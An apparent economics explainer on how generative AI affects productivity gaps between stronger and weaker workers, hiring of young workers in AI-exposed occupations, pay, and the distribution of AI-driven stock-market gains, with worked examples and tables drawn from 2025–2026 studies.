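Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can easily cost more than they bring in. Stronger performers found changes that suited their businesses, such as a new car-wash detergent or another source of power during blackouts. One of the researchers, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access", and that human coaches might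 help those who lack it.

Judgment may be only part of the explanation. An owner with savings or a good location can act on advice that a struggling owner can't afford to follow, and past profits reflect these advantages as well as skill.

The Kenyan trial is unusual in measuring money directly. If a business making $50 a month loses 8% and one making $200 gains 15%, the stronger business goes from making four times as much as the weaker one to five times as much.

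Some of the necessary skill is in using AI itself. In *Generative AI And The Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with either a chatbot or traditional materials. The chatbot raised average performance, but the gains depended on how well people could say what they wanted, interpret the answers and refine their requests. They also found that light training and guidance narrowed the spread without lowering the average, which suggests that this kind of inequality may be fairly easy to reduce.

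### AI agents

The user's skill still matters when an AI agent carries out many steps of a task by itself, at least for beginners. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming, between October 2025 and April 2026. When users seemed to be novices at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests. The rate was 28% to 33% for users who seemed to be at the intermediate level or above.

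Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For example, an accountant who knows which rules a script must follow can get a good script without knowing how to write one.

This doesn't show that experts gain more from agents, because experts would also do better without them. The accountant may have had no chance of writing the script alone, so reaching a 29% chance could be a bigger improvement than the programmer's. Anthropic also had Claude judge both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of a novice was that Claude kept correcting the user, so people may have been rated as novices partly because their sessions were going badly.

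*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 647 of Alibaba's customer-service workers in August 2024. Just under half supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, and took over when it failed. Chats got shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent handled. Workers did well when they took over a problem that was beyond the agent's abilities, and less well when the customer was already frustrated. The workers who do best at supervising an agent may therefore be different from those who do best at answering chats. They may, for example, be the ones who notice early that a conversation is going wrong.

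### Supplying skill or demanding judgment

These results make more sense if we separate how well people do a task from how well they judge AI's answers. Suppose Ann gets 50% of problems right on her own and notices 20% of AI's mistakes, while Ben gets 80% right and notices 90%. Both accept all of AI's correct answers. When they notice a mistake, they solve the problem themselves. With AI, the share each gets right is:

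share right = q + (1 − q) × v × s

Here q is the share of problems that AI gets right, v is the share of its mistakes that the person notices, and s is the share the person gets right alone.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| With AI that is right 80% of the time | 82% | 94% | 12 |
| With AI that is right 40% of the time | 46% | 83% | 37 |

When AI is usually right, it supplies the skill that Ann lacks, much as the customer-support assistant gave newcomers the best agents' answers. When it is usually wrong, users need to be able to reject its answers, and Ann would do better without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 improved consultants' answers on some tasks but could make them worse on tasks beyond its abilities.

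Ann might keep using bad AI because she can't tell that it's bad. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives another reason. In its mathematical model, handing work to AI can be the best choice for the worker even if she checks the output poorly and her employer gets worse results.

Better AI should therefore narrow gaps on any given task, and today's models are far better than the ones used in Kenya and the Philippines. But people also bring harder problems to better models, and judgment matters again on those problems. An AI that was right 99.9% of the time would remove almost all of the difference between Ann and Ben, but it would also remove much of the reason to employ either of them.

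### Do people get better with practice?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, as judged by Claude. The difference was still about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, which suggests that easier tasks don't fully explain it. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the user's country and the type of use.

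Even with these adjustments, we can't tell whether the users had improved. People who signed up early may have been programmers or enthusiasts who got good results from the start. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, leaving only the successful ones to count.

This second effect, known as survivorship bias, could produce the whole difference. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 60%. If everyone in the first half is still using Claude six months later, but only a third of the second half is, the average rises to 65% even though no one has improved.

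Anthropic acknowledges both problems. A better test would follow the same people over time, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. Their results during system crashes suggest that some of the learning is real. Even if the difference Anthropic found comes entirely from learning, latecomers could catch up after six months of practice.

### Better-paid work gets more computing power

Outside experiments, people often use different AI models. In its March report, Anthropic found that people on Claude's website and app used Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task normally pays, and almost twice as fast among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

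In June, Anthropic (2026) measured how many tokens (small pieces of text) Claude processes and generates in a conversation. Conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about work typical of the worst-paid third. The conversations about better-paid work had 1.5 times as many turns, and Claude wrote about a third more in each turn.

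The overall pattern had large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' work used a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' work. Much of the pattern reflects what people ask for, since building an app takes far more computation than explaining something. Anthropic also sees the task but not the user's pay, so a badly paid tutor who builds an app is counted as doing well-paid work.

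People who use more tokens don't necessarily gain more, because a short answer about a dangerous drug may be worth more than an app. But computation costs money. If agents keep getting more useful as people spend more on running them, a free chatbot will be a poor substitute for the agents a well-funded company can afford, even for a skilled user.

### Why equal skill need not mean equal pay

The customer-support study didn't measure pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. If the bonus is 30% of an agent's pay and rises in proportion to the number of issues she resolves, resolving 36% more raises her pay by about 11%. But if the company raises its targets to match, she might get nothing extra.

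In the trial of AI agents at Alibaba, the company paid workers for each simple chat they were responsible for, whether or not the AI had handled it. That let workers benefit from the time saved, but a company could instead pay less for chats that need only supervision.

Lichtinger argues that we can't learn much about inequality in general from experiments on a single task, because people in different jobs do different tasks. Suppose two lawyers produce work worth $100 and $80 an hour, and AI raises this to $110 and $100. The weaker lawyer has gained more. But if a cleaner produces $18 an hour with or without AI, the lawyers' average output has risen from five times the cleaner's to almost six times.

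The same problem arises within a profession. Junior lawyers draft memos while partners look after clients, and AI is better at memos. If both sat down to write the same memo with AI, the junior would probably gain more. At work, the partner may simply need fewer juniors, and no experiment that gives workers a tool and measures their output will detect that. (The evidence on hiring comes in the next section.)

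### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

A job's pay depends partly on how many people can do it. David Autor and Neil Thompson, economists at MIT, build on this in *Expertise* (2025). A job combines easy and hard tasks, and the worker must be able to do both. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and their pay can rise. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

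In a hypothetical city, 100 bookkeepers spend half their time entering invoices and half working out why accounts don't balance. Each finishes one set of accounts an hour, for which clients pay $40. Free AI then does half of the job, so each bookkeeper can finish two sets an hour.

If AI takes over the invoices, only 75 of the bookkeepers are good enough to solve difficult problems all day. Together they finish 150 sets an hour. They have to cut the price to $25 a set to find enough clients, but each of them now earns $50 an hour.

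If AI instead takes over the difficult problems, almost any careful person can do the rest. People who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere become bookkeepers until the job pays no more than that, which brings the price down to $10 a set. Small firms that used to do their own accounts become clients, and there is enough work for 150 bookkeepers.

| | Before AI | AI enters the invoices | AI solves the hard problems |
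|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a set of accounts | $40 | $25 | $10 |
| Sets finished per hour by each bookkeeper | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hourly pay | $40 | $50 | $20 |
| Number of bookkeepers | 100 | 75 | 150 |

AI saves the same amount of time in both cases, but pay rises by a quarter in one and halves in the other. Pay also depends on demand. If the 75 specialists had to cut their price to $15 to find enough clients, they would earn $30 an hour, less than before.

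When AI solves the hard problems, the pay gap between bookkeepers and low-paid workers narrows, but only because bookkeepers' pay falls by half. Newcomers to bookkeeping earn about what they could have earned elsewhere. Most of the gain goes to clients, who now pay a quarter of the old price.

Autor and Thompson studied about four decades of American data and found that pay rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the less expert tasks. The opposite happened where it removed the more expert tasks.

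The customer-support assistant seems closer to the second case, since it gave newcomers knowledge that agents used to spend months acquiring. The catching-up seen in the experiment could therefore lead to lower pay for experienced agents. In a separate model by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, AI's predicted effects on productivity widen pay gaps between occupations, while lower barriers to entry narrow them.

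### Autor's hope for middle-skill jobs

Autor nonetheless argued in 2024 that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people without elite qualifications do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. Earlier computers had done the opposite, replacing middle-class clerical workers and making graduates more valuable.

One of his examples is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. With good AI, nurse practitioners could treat more of the patients who now need a doctor. They could earn more while patients paid less, though doctors might lose some of their pay.

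This is like the bookkeeping example in which AI solves the hard problems, except that the newcomers need training of their own. Not everyone can become a nurse practitioner, so competition wouldn't push nurse practitioners' pay down to what an untrained person earns. Anthropic's results for AI agents offer some support, since people with a working knowledge of the task did almost as well as experts and much better than novices.

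The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have smaller and less equal effects on the labour market than the optimists do. The Kenyan trial shows that access to expert advice isn't enough to help people who can't tell which parts to follow. Lichtinger's point about automation also applies, because a clinic might use AI to replace some of a nurse's work as well as some of a doctor's.

Laws also limit what nurses may do, and doctors have good reason to defend those limits. But the biggest uncertainty is how good AI will become. Autor's hope depends on AI that can guide a trained nurse through a difficult diagnosis but cannot replace the nurse. That stage may last longer in nursing than in bookkeeping, because someone has to examine the patient.

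## Has AI changed pay and jobs yet, and for whom?

American data up to mid-2026 show no widespread job losses from AI. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment was 4.2% in June, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, and Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that lasting job losses might be inherent to the technology.

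The clearest sign of harm is among young people in jobs where AI can do much of the work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones.

### What the payroll data show

The study uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of these firms, which have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorts their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. A revised version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026.

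| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if their employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs, so the shortfall is 19%. Older workers in the same occupations have no comparable shortfall, though a general slump in demand for programmers or customer-service agents would have hurt them too.

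The shortfall has not grown from 13% to 19% in a year, because the two figures measure different things. The 19% is a simple comparison, which would have given 15% in July 2025. The 13% came from comparing jobs within the same firm. In simplified form, for each age group:

ln(expected employment) = firm in that month + firm's usual staffing of that exposure group + β

Here β is the change in a more exposed group relative to the least exposed one. If a bank cuts every team by a tenth, the first term absorbs the cut and β stays the same, but if it cuts only its junior analysts, β falls. This test is better than the simple comparison because it removes the effects of troubles that affect a whole firm. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers…* (2026), a summary of the revision, the researchers acknowledge that the within-firm estimates have become more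 sensitive to how they are calculated. The estimates still point to a decline.

The job market can be healthy overall despite a 19% shortfall among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, and many of the people who might have held them are probably working elsewhere or still studying.

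An effect of that size is easy to miss in economy-wide figures. Yale University's Budget Lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its 2025 report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, among several studies that found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement, but we can't learn much from it about one small age group.

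### Fewer people are getting hired

The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. If firms had been replacing existing staff with AI, that rate should have risen.

Other evidence also suggests that AI is reducing hiring more than it is causing layoffs. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), an Anthropic study based on survey data, found a 14% relative decline in the hiring of young workers into exposed occupations, though the result was "barely statistically significant". It found no effect on unemployment among the most exposed workers. People Anthropic interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. In California, however, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026)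 found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

A slowdown in hiring harms people without jobs rather than those who already have them. It is also harder to notice than layoffs, because companies don't have to announce that they didn't hire someone, and a graduate who takes a café job after sending 200 applications still counts as employed.

The type of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people mostly hand an occupation's tasks over to Claude (automation) or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less in an occupation one standard deviation above average on automation (higher than roughly five-sixths of occupations) than in an average one. The difference shrank steadily with age. Where people used Claude more as a helper, employment of workers over 40 grew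 slightly faster, by about 2 points for those aged 41 to 49.

A possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. A new accountant knows the rules on depreciation, which are in any textbook, while her manager also knows which clients hide things. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practice. The result for young workers is weak, however, because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

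### Could something other than AI explain it?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, which may hurt beginners first. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Also in 2022, a change in American tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of research and software development immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

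Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the occupations most exposed to AI with those least exposed and adjusting for other differences between them. The ranges in the table are based on their standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25, in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
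| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Some jobs that are very sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. The adjustment is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

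Over-hiring and the tax change should mostly have affected the technology sector. The gap for young workers was essentially unchanged when the researchers left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. Over-hiring and the tax change may still explain part of the decline among young programmers.

The role of remote work is more disputed. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with payroll data, even when they followed the method as closely as they could. Lambert and Schindler had used job advertisements and online professional profiles, and the two teams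 defined "junior" differently.

Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in jobs that need degrees, and those tend to be the jobs exposed to AI. But if AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Graduate occupations did badly whatever their exposure, which is evidence against a role for AI. There is also some evidence for it, because among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the exposed ones, with a visible gap up to the age of 30.

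Young people's employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT was released. It had risen by about 13 points on this measure early in the pandemic, when office workers could work from home and waiters couldn't, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which were over by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, but they might continue some other trend that had already started.

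Another possibility is that a slow job market is hurting anyone trying to enter it. Hiring and departures have both fallen at all ages since 2022. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on there being openings then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

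The decline may also be smaller nationally than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found office jobs in hospitals, schools or small firms that ADP's sample doesn't cover well.

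AI is probably one reason young people are finding it harder to get office jobs, since none of the other explanations predicts both that the gap would be concentrated in automated work and that it would keep widening. But 19% is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationally.

### Why pay has hardly moved

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, at every age. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Among older people starting new jobs, it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Both differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

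Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI. If a law firm halved its junior lawyers' bonuses, these data wouldn't show it. Firms are also reluctant to cut salaries, so pay may respond to AI more slowly than hiring does.

A more basic weakness of exposure studies is that they don't observe who uses AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard avoided this problem by linking Danish workers' answers about their chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. They found that chatbots had small effects on the labor market. If chatbots had quickly cut their users' hours or made them much better paid than colleagues in similar jobs, this method should have detected it.

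The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Comparing workers who use AI with workers who don't reveals little about people who never got hired. The Danish study also predates the AI agents that companies adopted in 2026, and Danish employers may adjust pay differently from American ones. Neither study provides much evidence that AI users' pay is already rising faster than their colleagues', even though experiments have found that AI raises many users' output.

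Workers' expectations are more divided. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that early-career respondents worried most about losing their jobs, while people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were frequent Claude users, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical jobs, so they don't represent workers in general.

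### Anthropic's own hiring

Anthropic is an extreme example of a company using AI for its own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's AI agents were running for six hours for every hour its employees worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, since one employee can start several agents and discard most of their output. Engineers produced more code, and sales staff closed more deals.

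The company also shifted its hiring towards experienced people. Since early 2025, the junior share has fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to extracts in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). When the company surveyed its managers in April, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

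These figures are consistent with Anthropic having more junior staff than before, because the company tripled in size in a year, while technical jobs fell from 61% to 56% of the total. If all these changes happened over the same period, its number of junior technical employees grew by about 80% (3 × 56/61 × 14/21 ≈ 1.84). It would have grown by about 175% if the junior share had stayed the same.

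Few companies are in Anthropic's position. Its staff build the models they use, and it can attract experienced engineers whom a regional insurer couldn't, so it has less need to train beginners. Because it is tripling in size, it may also want people who can work without much supervision, regardless of AI. Most of its software managers did not say that AI had made them hire less.

Anthropic also has an interest in saying that agents do junior engineers' work, since this is good publicity for its agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of an expected share listing. Still, parts of the report are unflattering to the company. Wilmers and colleagues say that its measures to protect staff, such as share ownership and moves to new roles, do not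 directly address the slowdown in junior hiring.

### Would losses in well-paid jobs make incomes more equal?

Workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be older, better educated, better paid and more likely to be women than other workers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2026) summary of Massenkoff and McCrory's study. If AI reduces their pay, wages could become more equal, but the result is different if AI takes away their jobs.

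Suppose 20 of 100 workers work in jobs exposed to AI and earn $100,000 each, and the other 80 earn $40,000 each. Suppose AI then either cuts pay in those 20 jobs by a tenth or eliminates two of them.

| | Gini of pay among people with jobs | Gini among all 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Exposed jobs pay 10% less | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Two people move to $40,000 jobs | 0.174 | 0.174 |
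| Two people find no work | 0.176 | 0.193 |

In the last row, wage inequality falls because the statistics no longer include the two people without wages, but inequality among all 100 people rises. Wage data alone could make AI appear to reduce inequality when it doesn't. Unemployment benefits, savings or a working spouse would lessen the effect on household incomes.

Not all jobs exposed to AI are well paid. Anthropic reports that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, many of which are modestly paid clerical jobs. Losing clerical jobs would do less to narrow the wage gap between the top and the middle than losing highly paid jobs would, and it could widen the gap between the middle and the bottom.

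So far the job losses have fallen on beginners, who earn less than their senior colleagues. If a firm has eight programmers on $120,000 and two on $70,000, their average pay is $110,000. If the two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $120,000, though nobody has had a raise. Average pay in exposed occupations could rise the same way, so an increase would be weak evidence that AI was raising workers' pay.

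The decline also varies by sex and location. In the ADP data, young women's employment has fallen more steeply than young men's, because more young women work in exposed occupations. Among young people in the most exposed occupations, employment fell by 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell most in the states that use Claude most heavily. This fits the idea that places that use AI more also have more jobs at risk from it, although those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

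American pay gaps narrowed after the pandemic, when wages grew fastest near the bottom. This began before ChatGPT, as restaurants and warehouses competed for scarce staff, so it should not be attributed to AI. More recent changes in wage growth at different percentiles are also hard to attribute to AI, because minimum wages, immigration and the demand for low-paid work all affect them, and the payroll data show little difference in base pay by exposure to AI. If fewer graduates get well-paid first jobs, the wage at the 90th percentile may also change even if no one's pay does, because a different worker is now at that percentile.

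The larger effect on pay may come later. Firms that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. If AI can't do experienced people's work by then, today's mid-career workers could become scarcer and better paid, while some of the people who missed out on a first job might never catch up.

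## Who has gained from the rise in AI-related share prices?

Most of the gain has gone to people who were already wealthy. In the second quarter of 2026, the value of American households' shares rose by $10.7 trillion to $74.0 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that the richest 1% of households held 51% of shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half held less than 1%.

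The table shows how much household wealth has grown, in trillions of dollars, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The figures for shares include shares held through mutual funds and workplace retirement accounts, such as 401(k)s.

| Date | Shares | Homes | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 143.1 |
| End of 2023 | 46.3 | 44.7 | 155.7 |
| End of 2024 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 168.7 |
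| End of 2025 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 182.3 |
| Mid-2026 | 74.0 | 49.8 | 195.9 |

Shares account for two-thirds of the increase in net worth. Part of their rise was a recovery from losses in 2022, when household shareholdings fell by $7.8 trillion in the second quarter alone. The totals include new purchases and are not adjusted for inflation.

The Federal Reserve is due to publish figures for the third quarter on 10 December 2026. They will probably show a much smaller gain, because the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose only 2% that quarter.

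### How a forecast becomes wealth

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. A simple model is:

price today = sum over future years t of (expected profit in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return that investors require. Dividing by (1 + r)^t makes distant profits worth less than immediate ones.

Suppose a company earns $10 a share every year and pays it all out, and investors require a 10% return. The share is worth $100. Investors then become convinced that AI will add another $10 a year from the sixth year on. Those extra profits are worth $62 today ($100 divided by 1.1^5), so the price jumps to $162, five years before the company earns any of the extra money.

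Whoever owns the share that day gets the whole $62. Someone who buys it the next morning pays $162 and, if the forecast is right, earns the same 10% a year as before. A young worker who starts saving after the jump has missed the gain but would share in the loss if the forecast proved wrong. A loss of confidence alone can also lower the price. If investors thought the extra profits had a 50% chance of arriving, the share would be worth $131. If they cut that chance to 25%, it would fall to $116, even with the company's current profits unchanged.

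Some of the expected profits have already arrived. Stephen Parker, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, called the 2026 rally "entirely earnings driven" (quoted in Cooper, 2026, *JPMorgan*), meaning that prices have risen because companies are earning more, not because investors are paying more for each dollar of profit.

A chipmaker's profits today come from companies that are building data centres because they expect to make money from AI later. If those companies lose confidence, the chipmaker's profits will fall, so the rally still depends partly on hope, even though current profits support it.

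### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Nobody can say exactly who has gained, partly because there is no agreed list of AI-related companies. Phillips (2026), in *AI vs. the rest of the economy*, puts the technology sector at roughly 40% of the S&P 500's value, or close to 50% with Meta and Amazon, which the index's publisher puts in other sectors. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, gets 48.7% from a list of 41 companies, including eight utilities, but admits that no such list is perfect. Hoffman (2026), in *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, gets 62% by counting 218 companies with a link to AI.

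Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d’IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026) attributes two-thirds of the S&P 500's gain since 2024 to 42 AI companies. AI itself may have caused less of the gain than that, because Amazon also sells groceries and Apple sells phones, and their shares would probably have risen somewhat without AI.

A rough correction is to assume that, without AI, these companies would have grown only as fast as the rest. Suppose an index is worth $100, of which AI companies make up $40. The AI companies then gain $40 and the others gain $20, so the index rises by $60. As in the real data, AI companies provide two-thirds of the rise and end up as half of the index. Their value has doubled, while the value of the others has risen by a third. If the AI companies had also gained a third, they would have added about $13. That leaves about $27, or 44% of the total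 rise, to attribute to AI.

If these proportions hold for the $35.4 trillion that household shareholdings have gained since 2022, AI companies contributed about $24 trillion of the gain, including about $16 trillion above ordinary growth. Both estimates are very rough because households also own small private firms and foreign shares, and the two-thirds figure covers a shorter period.

The true effect could lie outside this range. A bank's shares may have risen because investors expect AI to cut its costs, which would make the effect larger. But without AI, investors would have put some of the money into other companies, whose shares would then be worth more.

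### Sharing out $1 trillion

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the richest tenth of American households hold 88% of shares outside retirement accounts. If those shares rose in value by $1 trillion and each group gained in proportion to what it already owned, the richest tenth would gain $880 billion. Osmonbekov reports that the top 0.1%, or 136,779 households, have $16.2 trillion in shares and mutual funds, almost as much as the $16.7 trillion held by the rest of the top 1%. Her household count implies that there are about 1.37 million households in the top 1% and 68 million in the bottom half.

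| Households, by wealth | Share of the gain | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 25% | $1.8 million |
| Rest of the top 1% | 26% | $210,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 11% | $2,000 |
| Bottom half | under 1% | under $150 |

Households in the top 1% as a whole gain about $373,000 on average, roughly 0.8% of their existing wealth, while the bottom half gains about 0.2% of theirs. Relative inequality therefore rises along with the dollar gap, and the top 1%'s share of all wealth increases by about 0.1 percentage points.

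The actual rise in the second quarter was more than ten times as large. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) gives $55.0 trillion for the first quarter, and Osmonbekov's figures for the second add up to about $60.5 trillion. The difference is around $4 million per household in three months, including gains on other assets. (The Federal Reserve revises these estimates, so the exact change is uncertain.)

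The example exaggerates the concentration of gains because it leaves out workplace retirement accounts, which are spread more evenly. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) shows that the top 1%, excluding the top 0.1%, had only 10.6% of the money in these accounts in early 2026. Osmonbekov puts that group's share at about $1.7 trillion, so the accounts must contain about $16 trillion in total, some of it in bonds. The accounts therefore can't hold much more than a fifth of the $74 trillion in shares.

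Suppose, then, that $200 billion of the $1 trillion goes into retirement accounts, and that the whole top 1% gets 12% of that. Its average gain per household falls from $373,000 to about $316,000. If the bottom half had a tenth of the retirement money, which is probably an overestimate, its average gain would rise to about $400, more than double the earlier figure. The top 1% would still gain nearly 800 times as much per household.

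Traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income, hardly change the result. If a teacher's pension fund owns Nvidia shares and their price doubles, her pension usually stays the same, but her employer can more easily pay what it has already promised.

The example needs a second correction because it treats a rise in AI shares like a rise in any others. Eric Zwick, the Chicago economist, told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve's data assume every group owns the same mix of shares. The very rich could own more of the AI companies than the data imply, especially if they founded one. They could also own less, because the data count shares in privately held corporations, such as a family's chain of car dealerships, which may have gained nothing from AI.

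The figures for mid-2026 are also partly a projection. The Federal Reserve takes the distribution from a survey it conducts every three years, then carries it forward each quarter. The second-quarter estimates probably rest on the 2022 survey, because the Federal Reserve published them before it released the 2025 survey results in October 2026.

### Founders, employees and early investors

Some of the largest AI fortunes come from companies whose shares the public couldn't buy while their value was growing fastest. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a private AI company and an early engineer owns 0.01%. If investors value the company at $100 billion, the founder's stake is worth $2 billion and the engineer's is worth $10 million. If they later value it at $500 billion, the stakes are worth $10 billion and $50 million, or somewhat less if the company has issued new shares.

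The engineer is both a worker and an owner, and most of her gain would not appear in data on base pay. Two programmers with the same salary could end up with very different wealth if one works at an AI company and the other at an insurer.

A stock-market listing, like the one observers expected from Anthropic in 2026, gives these existing fortunes a public price and lets their owners sell, often after a waiting period. It also lets ordinary savers buy shares, directly or through index funds, but at a price that already includes the expected profits. They then share in any later gains or losses. If the company disappoints, people saving for retirement take the loss, while early investors who sold at the listing keep their money.

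Some of the earlier gains reach the public indirectly, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Anyone with an index fund that holds all three companies therefore has a tiny stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Wealth held in private companies is also harder to measure. The Federal Reserve's *DFA* includes both private and public corporations in its figures for corporate shares, but private companies' shares have no daily market price. The data assume that every group owns the same mix of shares, so they can't show whether a few hundred people own most of a particular AI company.

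### Foreign owners

American households held $55.2 trillion in shares at the end of 2024, while the Federal Reserve (2026) put the total value of corporate shares at $93.8 trillion. The other owners include traditional pension funds, other American institutions and foreign investors, so part of any gain from AI goes abroad. Americans also own shares in foreign chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, so they receive part of any gain there.

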